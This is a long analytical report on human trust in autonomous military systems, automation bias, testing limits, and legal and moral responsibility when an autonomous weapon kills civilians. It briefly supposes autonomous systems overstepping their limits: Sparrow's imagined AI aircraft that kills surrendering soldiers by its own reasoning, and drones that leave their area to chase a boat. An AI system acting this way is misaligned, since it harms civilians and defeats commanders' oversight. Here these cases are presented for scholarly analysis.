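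In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system designed to calibrate pilots' attention. Air Combat Evolution partly funded the work. Pilots did combat tasks during real manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it, their trust and task performance rose and their workload fell. The rise in trust is the least informative result, because the agents' control was only simulated and more trust is an improvement only if pilots had trusted too little. The better performance at lower workload is more encouraging, because it suggests pilots were dividing their attention more sensibly.

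### How much should a machine explain?

If operators misjudge a machine because they cannot tell what it is doing, an obvious remedy is to have it explain itself. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. For example, such an agent might show only its preferred vehicle and route, add its reasons, or add both its reasons and how uncertain it is.

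*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen and Barnes, 2016) comes from the same line of research, which included the IMPACT system for supervising a dozen vehicles. It reported that as transparency increased, teams performed better and participants calibrated their trust more appropriately. Better calibration is a stronger result than a rise in trust alone, because an operator who trusts the system enough to accept every first-choice plan will also accept the bad ones.

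Explanations might also make operators complacent, because a fluent explanation can reassure someone who has not checked it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) investigated this possibility in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* by varying how much of an agent's reasoning people could see. Later research suggests that explanations can encourage misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

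The most recent results from serving personnel are evidence against transparency. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), the U.S. Army study of automation that takes over tasks from busy pilots, tested 24 qualified Army aviators. Each did four sessions of a computer exercise with several simultaneous tasks, one session for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handover.

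| | Effect of explaining what the automation was doing and why | Effect of letting pilots choose when to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher | Depended on the display |
| Understanding of the situation | Worse | Better |
| Trust | No significant change | Higher, with better-calibrated reliance |

The aviators did best with voluntary handovers and no explanations, and worst with forced handovers and explanations. With voluntary handovers, they also spent less time needlessly watching tasks the software was handling. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving explanations off by default and offering them on demand or in particular phases of flight.

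These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones. Mercado's participants had judging the agent's plan as a central part of their job, so information about the plan helped them. The aviators were already handling several tasks, and an explanation was one more thing to read. On that interpretation, a commander who is about to send a vehicle away for three weeks should get a full explanation of its plan, while a pilot in a fight should get very little. Nobody has shown this directly, and a computer exercise with 24 aviators is limited evidence for a rule about cockpits.

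### Who follows wrong advice?

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Case studies cannot establish how common the bias is, because investigators study accidents, not the many uneventful days when operators relied on automation.

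In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

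People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answers on its advice. The estimated probability of a change was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces overconfidence. But few of the 9,000 people were at the expert end, and only 25 answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

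A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them choose when to follow the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults were suitable participants because there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Their later work casts doubt on that. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

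| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows may include more rounds than Kahn and colleagues describe. They say the rows cover easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted a participant's first answer, 516 of them for the cadets. But 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, which gives 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524. If the count includes all of these rounds, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed, so the 44 percent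 would greatly overstate distrust.

The finding about wrong advice holds up better. A statistical model fitted only to rounds with wrong AI advice estimated that cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove that it does. The cadets volunteered, all were in the U.S. Army's system, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

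Results from students and the public are therefore a poor guide to how much soldiers will rely on a machine. Even the direction of the difference varies. Lee and See cite research in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students, whereas the cadets relied on it less than the public. General mechanisms, such as the influence of people's confidence in their own ability, may carry over better. Among the 9,000 adults, those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

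These experiments are limited as evidence about delegated goals in two ways. The advice was scripted, so nobody had to detect the often plausible errors that current AI systems make. They also tested only whether people act on bad advice, while a commander who has delegated a long mission is more at risk of the opposite error, doing nothing because no alert has arrived.

### The cost of overriding a good machine

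Distrust can do as much harm as over-trust. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

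A human check does not always make a machine's decisions more accurate. Suppose a machine identifies 90 percent of aircraft correctly and its operator 80 percent, with independent errors and only two possible answers. Only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of cases, and only the operator is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent. An operator who overrides the machine at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. One who overrides it in half of the cases where only the operator is right, and never overrides it wrongly, raises accuracy to 94 percent. But if that operator also overrides a quarter of the correct answers they disagree with, accuracy falls by 4.5 points to 89.5 percent, slightly below that of the machine alone.

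This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An army may reasonably accept lower overall accuracy if the operator's checks prevent attacks on civilians but let a few more enemy aircraft through. Still, a person's ability to override the machine improves safety only if the person is better than the machine at the cases in which they step in.

Harmful overrides are also harder to find than harmful obedience. When an operator follows bad advice, the record contains the advice and the damage. But if an operator turns an aircraft away from a search that would have found the trucks, nobody learns that the search would have succeeded. Units could reduce this bias by replaying overridden missions in a simulator, though the replay's accuracy depends on how well it models what the trucks would have done.

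### From short tasks to long goals

The trust in these experiments mostly concerned tasks that lasted seconds or minutes. An operator who has watched an aircraft keep a truck in view hundreds of times has good reason to trust it to do that again, but much less reason to trust it to decide, over several days, which trucks to follow.

One reason is the number of trials. If a machine succeeds in all *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below:

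1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An aircraft that follows a truck for a minute at a time can complete 3,000 trials in 50 hours of flying. If all of them succeed, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1 percent. An undersea vehicle on three-week surveys needs 30 weeks to complete ten. Even if all ten succeed, the limit is 26 percent, and a vehicle that fails one survey in five could produce the same record. Bringing the limit below 1 percent would take 299 flawless surveys, or about 17 years for a single vehicle.

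The short-task figure also makes the vehicle look more reliable than it is, because successive minutes of one flight share the same weather and terrain and so are not fully independent. Conditions vary much more on a long mission, where the vehicle may face storms, fishing fleets and worn-out parts in combinations that no earlier mission contained.

Small failure rates also accumulate. If a mission needs all of its 500 steps to succeed and each has a 99.9 percent chance, the mission succeeds only about 61 percent of the time (0.999^500), unless the machine can recover from errors. A mission can also fail when the machine carries out every step correctly. The two aircraft that left the strait to chase a boat, for example, may have flown the chase without error.

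Learning is even harder when failures show up late. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For most of that day, the faulty system seemed to the crew much like a working one. A commander who hears from a vehicle every two days can develop false confidence in the same way. Good luck adds to that confidence, since a survey that finished on time may have succeeded only because no fishing fleet appeared.

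With so little performance to go on, trust in a machine with a long-term goal has to rest more on the other grounds Lee and See identify, which are how the machine makes its choices and whether its designers had the mission in mind. People tend to rely on observed behaviour instead. In the research Lee and See review, trust that begins this way often develops into a general faith in the machine, so a commander impressed by its flying can easily assume that its judgement is equally good.

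### What testing can establish

Tests can reveal faults and establish an upper limit on the failure rate for specific functions and conditions. They can also show whether a machine detects when it is in difficulty and reports this accurately, which matters more the longer it works alone. But each result applies only to the software version tested. After an overnight rewrite like those on the X-62A, engineers have to repeat at least some of the earlier tests or argue convincingly that the change could not affect the results.

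Tests of people have a similar weakness, because researchers have to include enough failures to study. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* describes an experiment in which pilots each supervised four simulated aircraft in six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable aircraft. Pilots on real missions might go months without a fault. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pilots who are vigilant in such an experiment may therefore become less so in service, especially if the machine is more reliable.

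No test can cover an enemy who studies the machine and looks for conditions the testers left out, or show that a commander has chosen a sensible goal. The label "tested" is also only as reliable as the testing behind it. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when an adviser was described as extensively tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is a sound habit, but the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Before relying on such a label, a commander needs to know which version the testers examined, how often, for how long and in what conditions.

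Designers can also help people calibrate their trust by making the machine easier to predict. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a flight-simulator study of maritime surveillance in which non-pilots worked with two kinds of automated pilot. One followed waypoints and relied on the person to steer it away from dangerous enemy ships, while the other avoided the ships by itself. The second suffered less damage and made the team's performance more predictable, although missions took longer.

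For long-term goals, a military can extend in stages the time a machine works alone, for example from six hours to a day and then to three days, and review its choices after each mission before extending the time again. Exercises can include deliberate faults late in a mission, when supervisors have stopped expecting them. This is slow and still leaves few trials at the longest durations, but those trials involve the kind of decision that the commander intends to delegate.

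## Who answers in law when a delegated mission causes unlawful harm?

For one night's mission, a colonel gives an armed, uncrewed aircraft the goal of destroying the fuel trucks that supply an enemy brigade, anywhere along 30 kilometres of road. A sergeant loads the target profile, the description that the software compares with what the aircraft's sensors detect. Jamming cuts the radio link an hour after take-off. At five in the morning, the software classifies four tankers outside a village as fuel trucks, and the aircraft attacks them. The tankers hold drinking water, and the attack kills eleven villagers who were queuing for it.

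No court can try the aircraft, and whether anyone else is legally responsible for the eleven deaths depends largely on what the colonel, the sergeant and the company that wrote the software knew beforehand, so the deaths could be a war crime, a disciplinary offence or a lawful accident.

### The state

State responsibility is the broadest route to legal accountability. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of a state's armed forces are attributable to it, so nobody has to find an individual guilty or decide who made the crucial mistake.

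The relevant obligations come mainly from international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, and some apply long before any attack. For example, states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review the legality of new weapons. If the colonel's state had joined and never reviewed the aircraft, it would have breached this obligation even if the aircraft had never fired.

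It is less clear whether the strike itself was a breach. The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but a particular obligation may. The Protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack, and some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks. On that reading, a sincere mistake about the tankers does not break the rule, although indifference to whether they were civilian could break the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Governments also disagree about malfunctions. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" from their autonomous weapons, including when these malfunction. The two positions are closer than they look, because the Swiss wording does not specify when a malfunction makes an attack unlawful.

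A state that has committed a breach owes full reparation for the injury, but it is other states that can invoke its responsibility. The villagers' government could do so, but it might be too weak to press the claim, depend on the attacker for its defence, or give up the claim in a peace settlement. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, points to a more basic obstacle, which is that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for their losses in war and makes nobody liable for unintended, lawful harm. Even a determined government has no claim if the strike was a reasonable mistake.

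The villagers may also be unable to sue in national courts. American law lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs, but not for those arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. The villagers would also struggle to prove their case. Bo and colleagues note that states do not have to disclose how they review weapons or investigate serious breaches, and the military that launched the aircraft holds its logs.

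### What the colonel had to do before the launch

The colonel's own duties come mainly from Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but the core duties also bind every state as customary law.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and it rules out attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. The colonel aimed at fuel trucks, which can be military objectives, but named a type of vehicle and a stretch of road instead of particular trucks. Article 51 forbids treating several distinct objectives as one. Bo and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a weapon that attacks many separate targets without human authorisation breaks this rule, or complies with it when the targets belong to a larger, coherent objective such as a supply line. Fuel trucks are also a harder case than tanks, because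 a tank is military by nature, while a fuel truck is military only because of how it is used, which a camera may not be able to detect.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack that is expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns expectations, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Suppose the colonel made the estimate at nine in the evening, when the road was empty, nearly eight hours before the villagers began queuing. Lawyers have not settled how far ahead of an attack a commander can make this estimate and still reasonably foresee the effects.

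*Precaution* means taking constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Jamming prevented the colonel from cancelling the attack at five in the morning, but the colonel could have foreseen this the evening before and ordered the aircraft to hold fire without a link, stay away from villages or attack only moving convoys. Some lawyers apply precautions only at the moment of attack, while others extend them back to the programming, partly because the duty of constant care covers military operations in general. The wider reading suits delegation better because a commander who hands over a goal makes most of the important choices before take-off.

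Many lawyers judge these choices by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. That standard is disputed, and it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 percent of the time is indiscriminate, and conclude that nobody can answer in the abstract because it depends on the setting and on how similar weapons perform.

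### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A breach of these duties can make the state responsible. To convict the colonel of a war crime, a prosecutor also has to prove a guilty state of mind. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but it may be evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets a general standard of "intent and knowledge" in Article 30. Under that article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead, and national laws set their own standards.

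| The colonel's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute | National law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the villagers | War crime | War crime | War crime |
| Was virtually certain that civilians would die | War crime | War crime | Generally counts as intent |
| Saw a serious risk and went ahead | War crime on the prevailing reading | Disputed; many scholars say no | Varies |
| Should have seen the risk but did not | No war crime | No war crime | A crime in some states, a disciplinary matter in others |
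| Could not have foreseen it | No war crime | No war crime | Generally no crime |

The table covers attacks directed at civilians. If the colonel had aimed at real fuel trucks, knowing the blast would kill bystanders, the charge would depend on whether the expected deaths were excessive.

The middle row matters most for delegated missions, because commanders who send out autonomous weapons will often know of some risk without wanting any civilian to die. Suppose the colonel launched after reading in a test report that the software often confuses water tankers with fuel tankers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and international tribunals have held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, so the colonel may have committed a war crime under the Protocol. Many scholars think that Article 30 excludes recklessness, so the colonel might escape conviction at the International Criminal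 Court.

National legal systems differ on when a person is criminally liable for harm they foresaw but did not intend. Common-law countries such as Britain and the United States use recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm. Most European states use *dolus eventualis*, which generally requires the person to have foreseen the harm and either accepted it or been indifferent to it. A colonel who sincerely hoped that no water tankers would be on the road looks reckless, but has a better defence against *dolus eventualis*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers *dolus eventualis*.

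The Protocol also requires more for a war crime than the Statute does. It makes an unlawful attack a war crime only if civilians are killed or injured, while the Statute makes it a crime to direct the attack intentionally, whatever the result. The Statute's rule helps a prosecutor who cannot reconstruct how the software's decision led to the deaths.

If the colonel never opened the test report, the failure is negligence, which is not enough for a war crime under either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and in the United States ordinary laws on negligent killing might apply. But soldiers are generally immune from prosecution under ordinary criminal law for violence that complies with the law of war, so a prosecutor would first have to show that the strike violated that law.

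The colonel could also argue that commanders have to rely on other people's work. Bo and colleagues accept that users may assume developers and testers acted in good faith. But if the manual, drawing on the weapon's legal review, said not to use the aircraft near villages, ignoring it would be evidence of what the colonel knew. Automation bias and a confusing display could support the colonel's defence, because they can keep users from noticing a risk.

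In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) expected autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and argued that nobody can or should be criminally liable in those cases. A strike in July 2026 may come close to such a case. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts from press reports that Russian operators programmed an AI-guided drone to destroy propane tanks at a Ukrainian petrol station. The drone flew without a link to any operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. He argues that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. That is true, but on this account the drone crashed on its way to the target, as a simpler missile might have done, so the case is better evidence about malfunctions than about software choosing the wrong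 people.

Repeated use makes intent harder to assess. Suppose tests show that one in twenty vehicles the software attacks is civilian. Each attack then carries a 5 percent risk of hitting a civilian vehicle. Over 100 attacks, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent. A prosecutor might argue that the colonel was aware that civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that every long campaign includes mistakes and that a court has to judge each attack separately. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads the law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack, which favours the defence.

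The sergeant's legal position would be unclear if the link had held. An operator who watches the aircraft turn toward the queue and does not press "abort" has failed to act, and lawyers disagree about whether that failure counts as committing the crime. The Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act under a duty. But the Rome Statute has no general rule on failures to act, because its drafters could not agree on one. A sergeant "on the loop" might therefore be guilty in one jurisdiction and not another.

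### Does command responsibility fill the gap?

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they culpably failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the Court can try;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
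- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

The doctrine is attractive here because its "should have known" standard is lower than Article 30's and could cover a colonel who neglected to read reports. The customary rule uses "had reason to know", which arguably requires some warning sign. The ICRC stresses that the doctrine does not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and that commanders need take only the steps within their power.

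The doctrine is hard to apply to the strike because it requires somebody else to have committed a crime. An aircraft cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge, and the Court tries only human beings. If the software alone went wrong, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent.

According to Bo and colleagues, some lawyers nevertheless see a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon as similar to that with a human subordinate. The analogy fails on both control and punishment. A colonel controls soldiers through orders, training and discipline, but control over an aircraft depends on its programming and on the ability to change its instructions or override it. Jamming removed that ability an hour into the flight. Afterwards the colonel could ground the aircraft or have engineers rewrite its software, but neither would count as punishment.

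Command responsibility still applies to the people around the machine. If the sergeant, wanting more hits, widened the target profile to include any large vehicle, knowing that only villagers drove there at dawn, that could be a war crime. A colonel who had heard of the sergeant doing this before and did nothing could be liable too. But the doctrine lowers the standard of knowledge only for the commander. If the sergeant widened the profile by carelessly ticking the wrong box, there was no war crime under either treaty, so the colonel cannot be liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent one.

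The colonel's decision to use the weapon is a good reason to investigate the colonel, but it does not establish the state of mind needed for a conviction. People who consider the doctrine of command responsibility unnecessary often argue that the colonel is directly responsible for that decision, just as a commander is responsible for ordering an artillery barrage. A prosecutor relying on this argument would still have to show what the colonel knew about the risk to anyone else, because the decision was to attack fuel trucks, which may have been lawful.

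Courts would also need to know how a careful commander would use such a machine. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes an officer with 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI model has recommended with a stated confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser has 30 seconds. The officer did not build the model and cannot fully audit it, but is answerable for the strike. According to the article, published Australian doctrine sets no operational standard for this decision. Without one, an investigator has to work out afterwards what the officer should have done in those 90 seconds.

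### Engineers and manufacturers

An engineer who deliberately designed the profile to pick out civilians could be criminally responsible. Carelessness is more likely, such as a company training the software on thousands of pictures of fuel tankers and almost none of water tankers. Helping to commit a war crime is an offence only if someone committed or attempted the crime, so the engineer cannot be guilty of assisting one if neither the colonel nor the sergeant did so. The state may answer for the engineers' conduct if they built an unlawful weapon as part of a state project, or for its own failure to review a weapon it bought from them.

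The remaining legal route is a claim for money. "You don't really have liability in war," Peter Asaro, a scholar who opposes autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute. He said the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but a person wrongly targeted by the weapon would not be in the same position.

American contractors also have their own defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that design. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers in the specifications.

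The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limits of this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb there that killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued the contractor for negligent supervision. Lower courts rejected his claim because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that contractors in a war zone have no blanket protection when the military neither ordered nor authorised what they did.

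The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air-conditioning unit and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer chooses how to build the unit and remains subject to state safety law. On the same reasoning, if a military contract required software that finds 95 percent of fuel trucks and left the training pictures to the company, the company could be liable for leaving out pictures of water tankers. It would have a much better defence if the military had approved the exact set of pictures after the company warned it about water tankers. A contractor that receives a goal may therefore face more legal risk than one that receives a detailed specification.

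*Hencely* might not help the villagers. Hencely was an American soldier, and he blamed the contractor for breaking the military's instructions. The military chose to launch the tanker strike, so the company would argue that the attack was the military's own decision, which the Court's reasoning still protects. Foreign victims would also have to persuade an American court to hear the case. The three dissenting judges thought such suits would expose combat decisions to judicial scrutiny and sensitive documents to disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that Congress could restore the wider protection or narrow it further.

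### War torts

Crootof proposes to remedy this gap by making states pay. Her 2016 article, *War Torts*, compares autonomous weapons to the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents prompted the growth of modern tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. She argues that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no person acted wilfully. The villagers' side would have to show that the aircraft violated the law, but not what the colonel had read or why the software chose the tankers. A state that expected to pay for such mistakes would also have a reason to buy better software.

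If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, a family whose relatives died in the tanker strike could receive compensation, while a family bereaved by a badly aimed artillery shell would receive nothing. An army might even choose a less accurate, non-autonomous weapon to avoid paying compensation. Crootof's 2022 article starts from the wider problem that no one owes anything for lawful but unintended harm in war, whatever the weapon. Covering all such harm would remove the inconsistency but cost states much more, and the states that fight most often have the least reason to agree.

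Compensation also does not replace punishment. Human Rights Watch (2015), which judged existing legal mechanisms inadequate for fully autonomous weapons, argued that holding a perpetrator responsible gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. A war tort would not do that. If the colonel had been reckless, a payment from the treasury should come on top of a prosecution. If nobody was guilty, there is no one to condemn, and compensation is the most the villagers could fairly receive. (Whether it is acceptable to use a machine that can leave nobody guilty is a moral question.)

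### Military discipline

An armed force can discipline its own members without proving a war crime. American military law defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have used in similar circumstances. A colonel who skipped the test report might fall below that standard without intending any harm. In some countries, failing to seek precise information about a target can be an administrative offence or grounds for discipline. Depending on national rules, the colonel might receive a reprimand or lose the command.

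Discipline also covers small failures that contribute to an accident. The sergeant may have loaded last month's profile, a staff officer may have left the village off the map, and a maintenance crew may have skipped a sensor test. None of these is a war crime, but each can breach an order or a procedure. For war crimes, Article 87 of the Protocol, as the ICRC summarises it, obliges commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the authorities. A colonel who hid the results of the strike could therefore be punished for the concealment, whether or not the launch is found unlawful.

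Investigators need records to establish any of this. The aircraft's logs may show which profile it carried and what its sensors detected, but may not explain why the software classified a water tanker as a fuel truck. The article on The Cove proposes that units keep a record of every AI-derived strike, listing the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Such a record would help investigators distinguish a commander who checked carefully but was unlucky from one who did not check.

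The weakness of discipline is that the military investigates itself. It may keep the findings secret, and it has an interest in calling the strike an accident. A reprimand also gives the villagers no compensation. The military can discipline only people who serve in it or work for it. It can punish the sergeant for loading the wrong profile, but the engineer who left water tankers out of the training images works for a private company and may never have to explain that choice to the military.

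## What happens to responsibility as machines take on harder tasks?

If the colonel and the sergeant were careful and the software still mistook water tankers for fuel trucks, the law may find nobody guilty of killing the eleven villagers. Ordinary accidents can also end with nobody guilty. Some philosophers think this outcome is worse when a machine chose the target, because the people who would normally answer for that choice did not make it. They call this a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Others deny that such gaps exist, or that they matter much.

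### Machines that learn in use

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. If it behaves as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, unless the candle exploded. The argument then runs as follows:

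1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, so they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. Operators control a machine because the manual lets them predict what it will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
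5. Society therefore faces harms for which nobody is fairly responsible.

Matthias's main example is a vehicle on Mars, about 20 minutes away by radio. If a technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its own route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that no command from Earth sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

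The third premise generalizes too quickly from particular events to kinds of event. Anyone could have predicted that the vehicle would sometimes fall into a hole, though nobody could have predicted this one. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. But people often answer for risks that they know only statistically. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even without knowing beforehand whom the car would hit, or whether it would hit anyone. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. That concession shifts attention from what the machine did to the decision to release it.

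The fourth premise is also less convincing for weapons than for the planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis that Matthias has in mind, because an army usually has another way to destroy fuel trucks.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A person who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

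1. For a war to be fought justly, someone must be justly responsible for the deaths in it, and especially for the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. Either they warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, or it made a choice that they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
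4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer punishment can be responsible.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. An army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He also argues from consequences, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible for them. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

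On the fourth premise, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, confining it or destroying it. None of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put someone at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines this part of the argument as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Showing that a machine could be punished would help little with today's weapons, which are nowhere near meeting Sparrow's conditions.

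Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand enough to be blamed. The comparison also weakens his argument that nobody can be blamed for what the machines do, because most people readily blame the adults who send children to fight. People may blame those adults mainly for sending the children, which would be wrong even if the children killed nobody, but they still find someone to blame.

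### Commanders accept known risks

An obvious reply is that a commander who launches a weapon is responsible for the results because he or she accepts the risk that it will hit the wrong people. This contradicts Sparrow's premise about the commander, because it bases responsibility on the decision to launch instead of on control over each later choice. It also contradicts the claim that control requires prediction in Matthias's sense.

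Sparrow considers the reply that the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does. He compares this with long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing answers for shells that land off target. He accepts the comparison for existing weapons. For more advanced ones, he objects that it treats autonomy as mere unpredictability, although armies want these weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. He thinks an autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it *could* choose differently, but admits that the nature of this "could" remains somewhat mysterious.

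A poorly understood property of an autonomous weapon's software is a weak reason to excuse a commander. Suppose a colonel knows that one artillery mission in 100 kills civilians, that one launch of an autonomous weapon in 100 does too, and expects the same military gain from both. If the colonel must answer for deaths caused by the artillery, it is hard to see why the software should make a difference. Responsibility should depend on what the colonel knew about the risk and whether it was worth taking.

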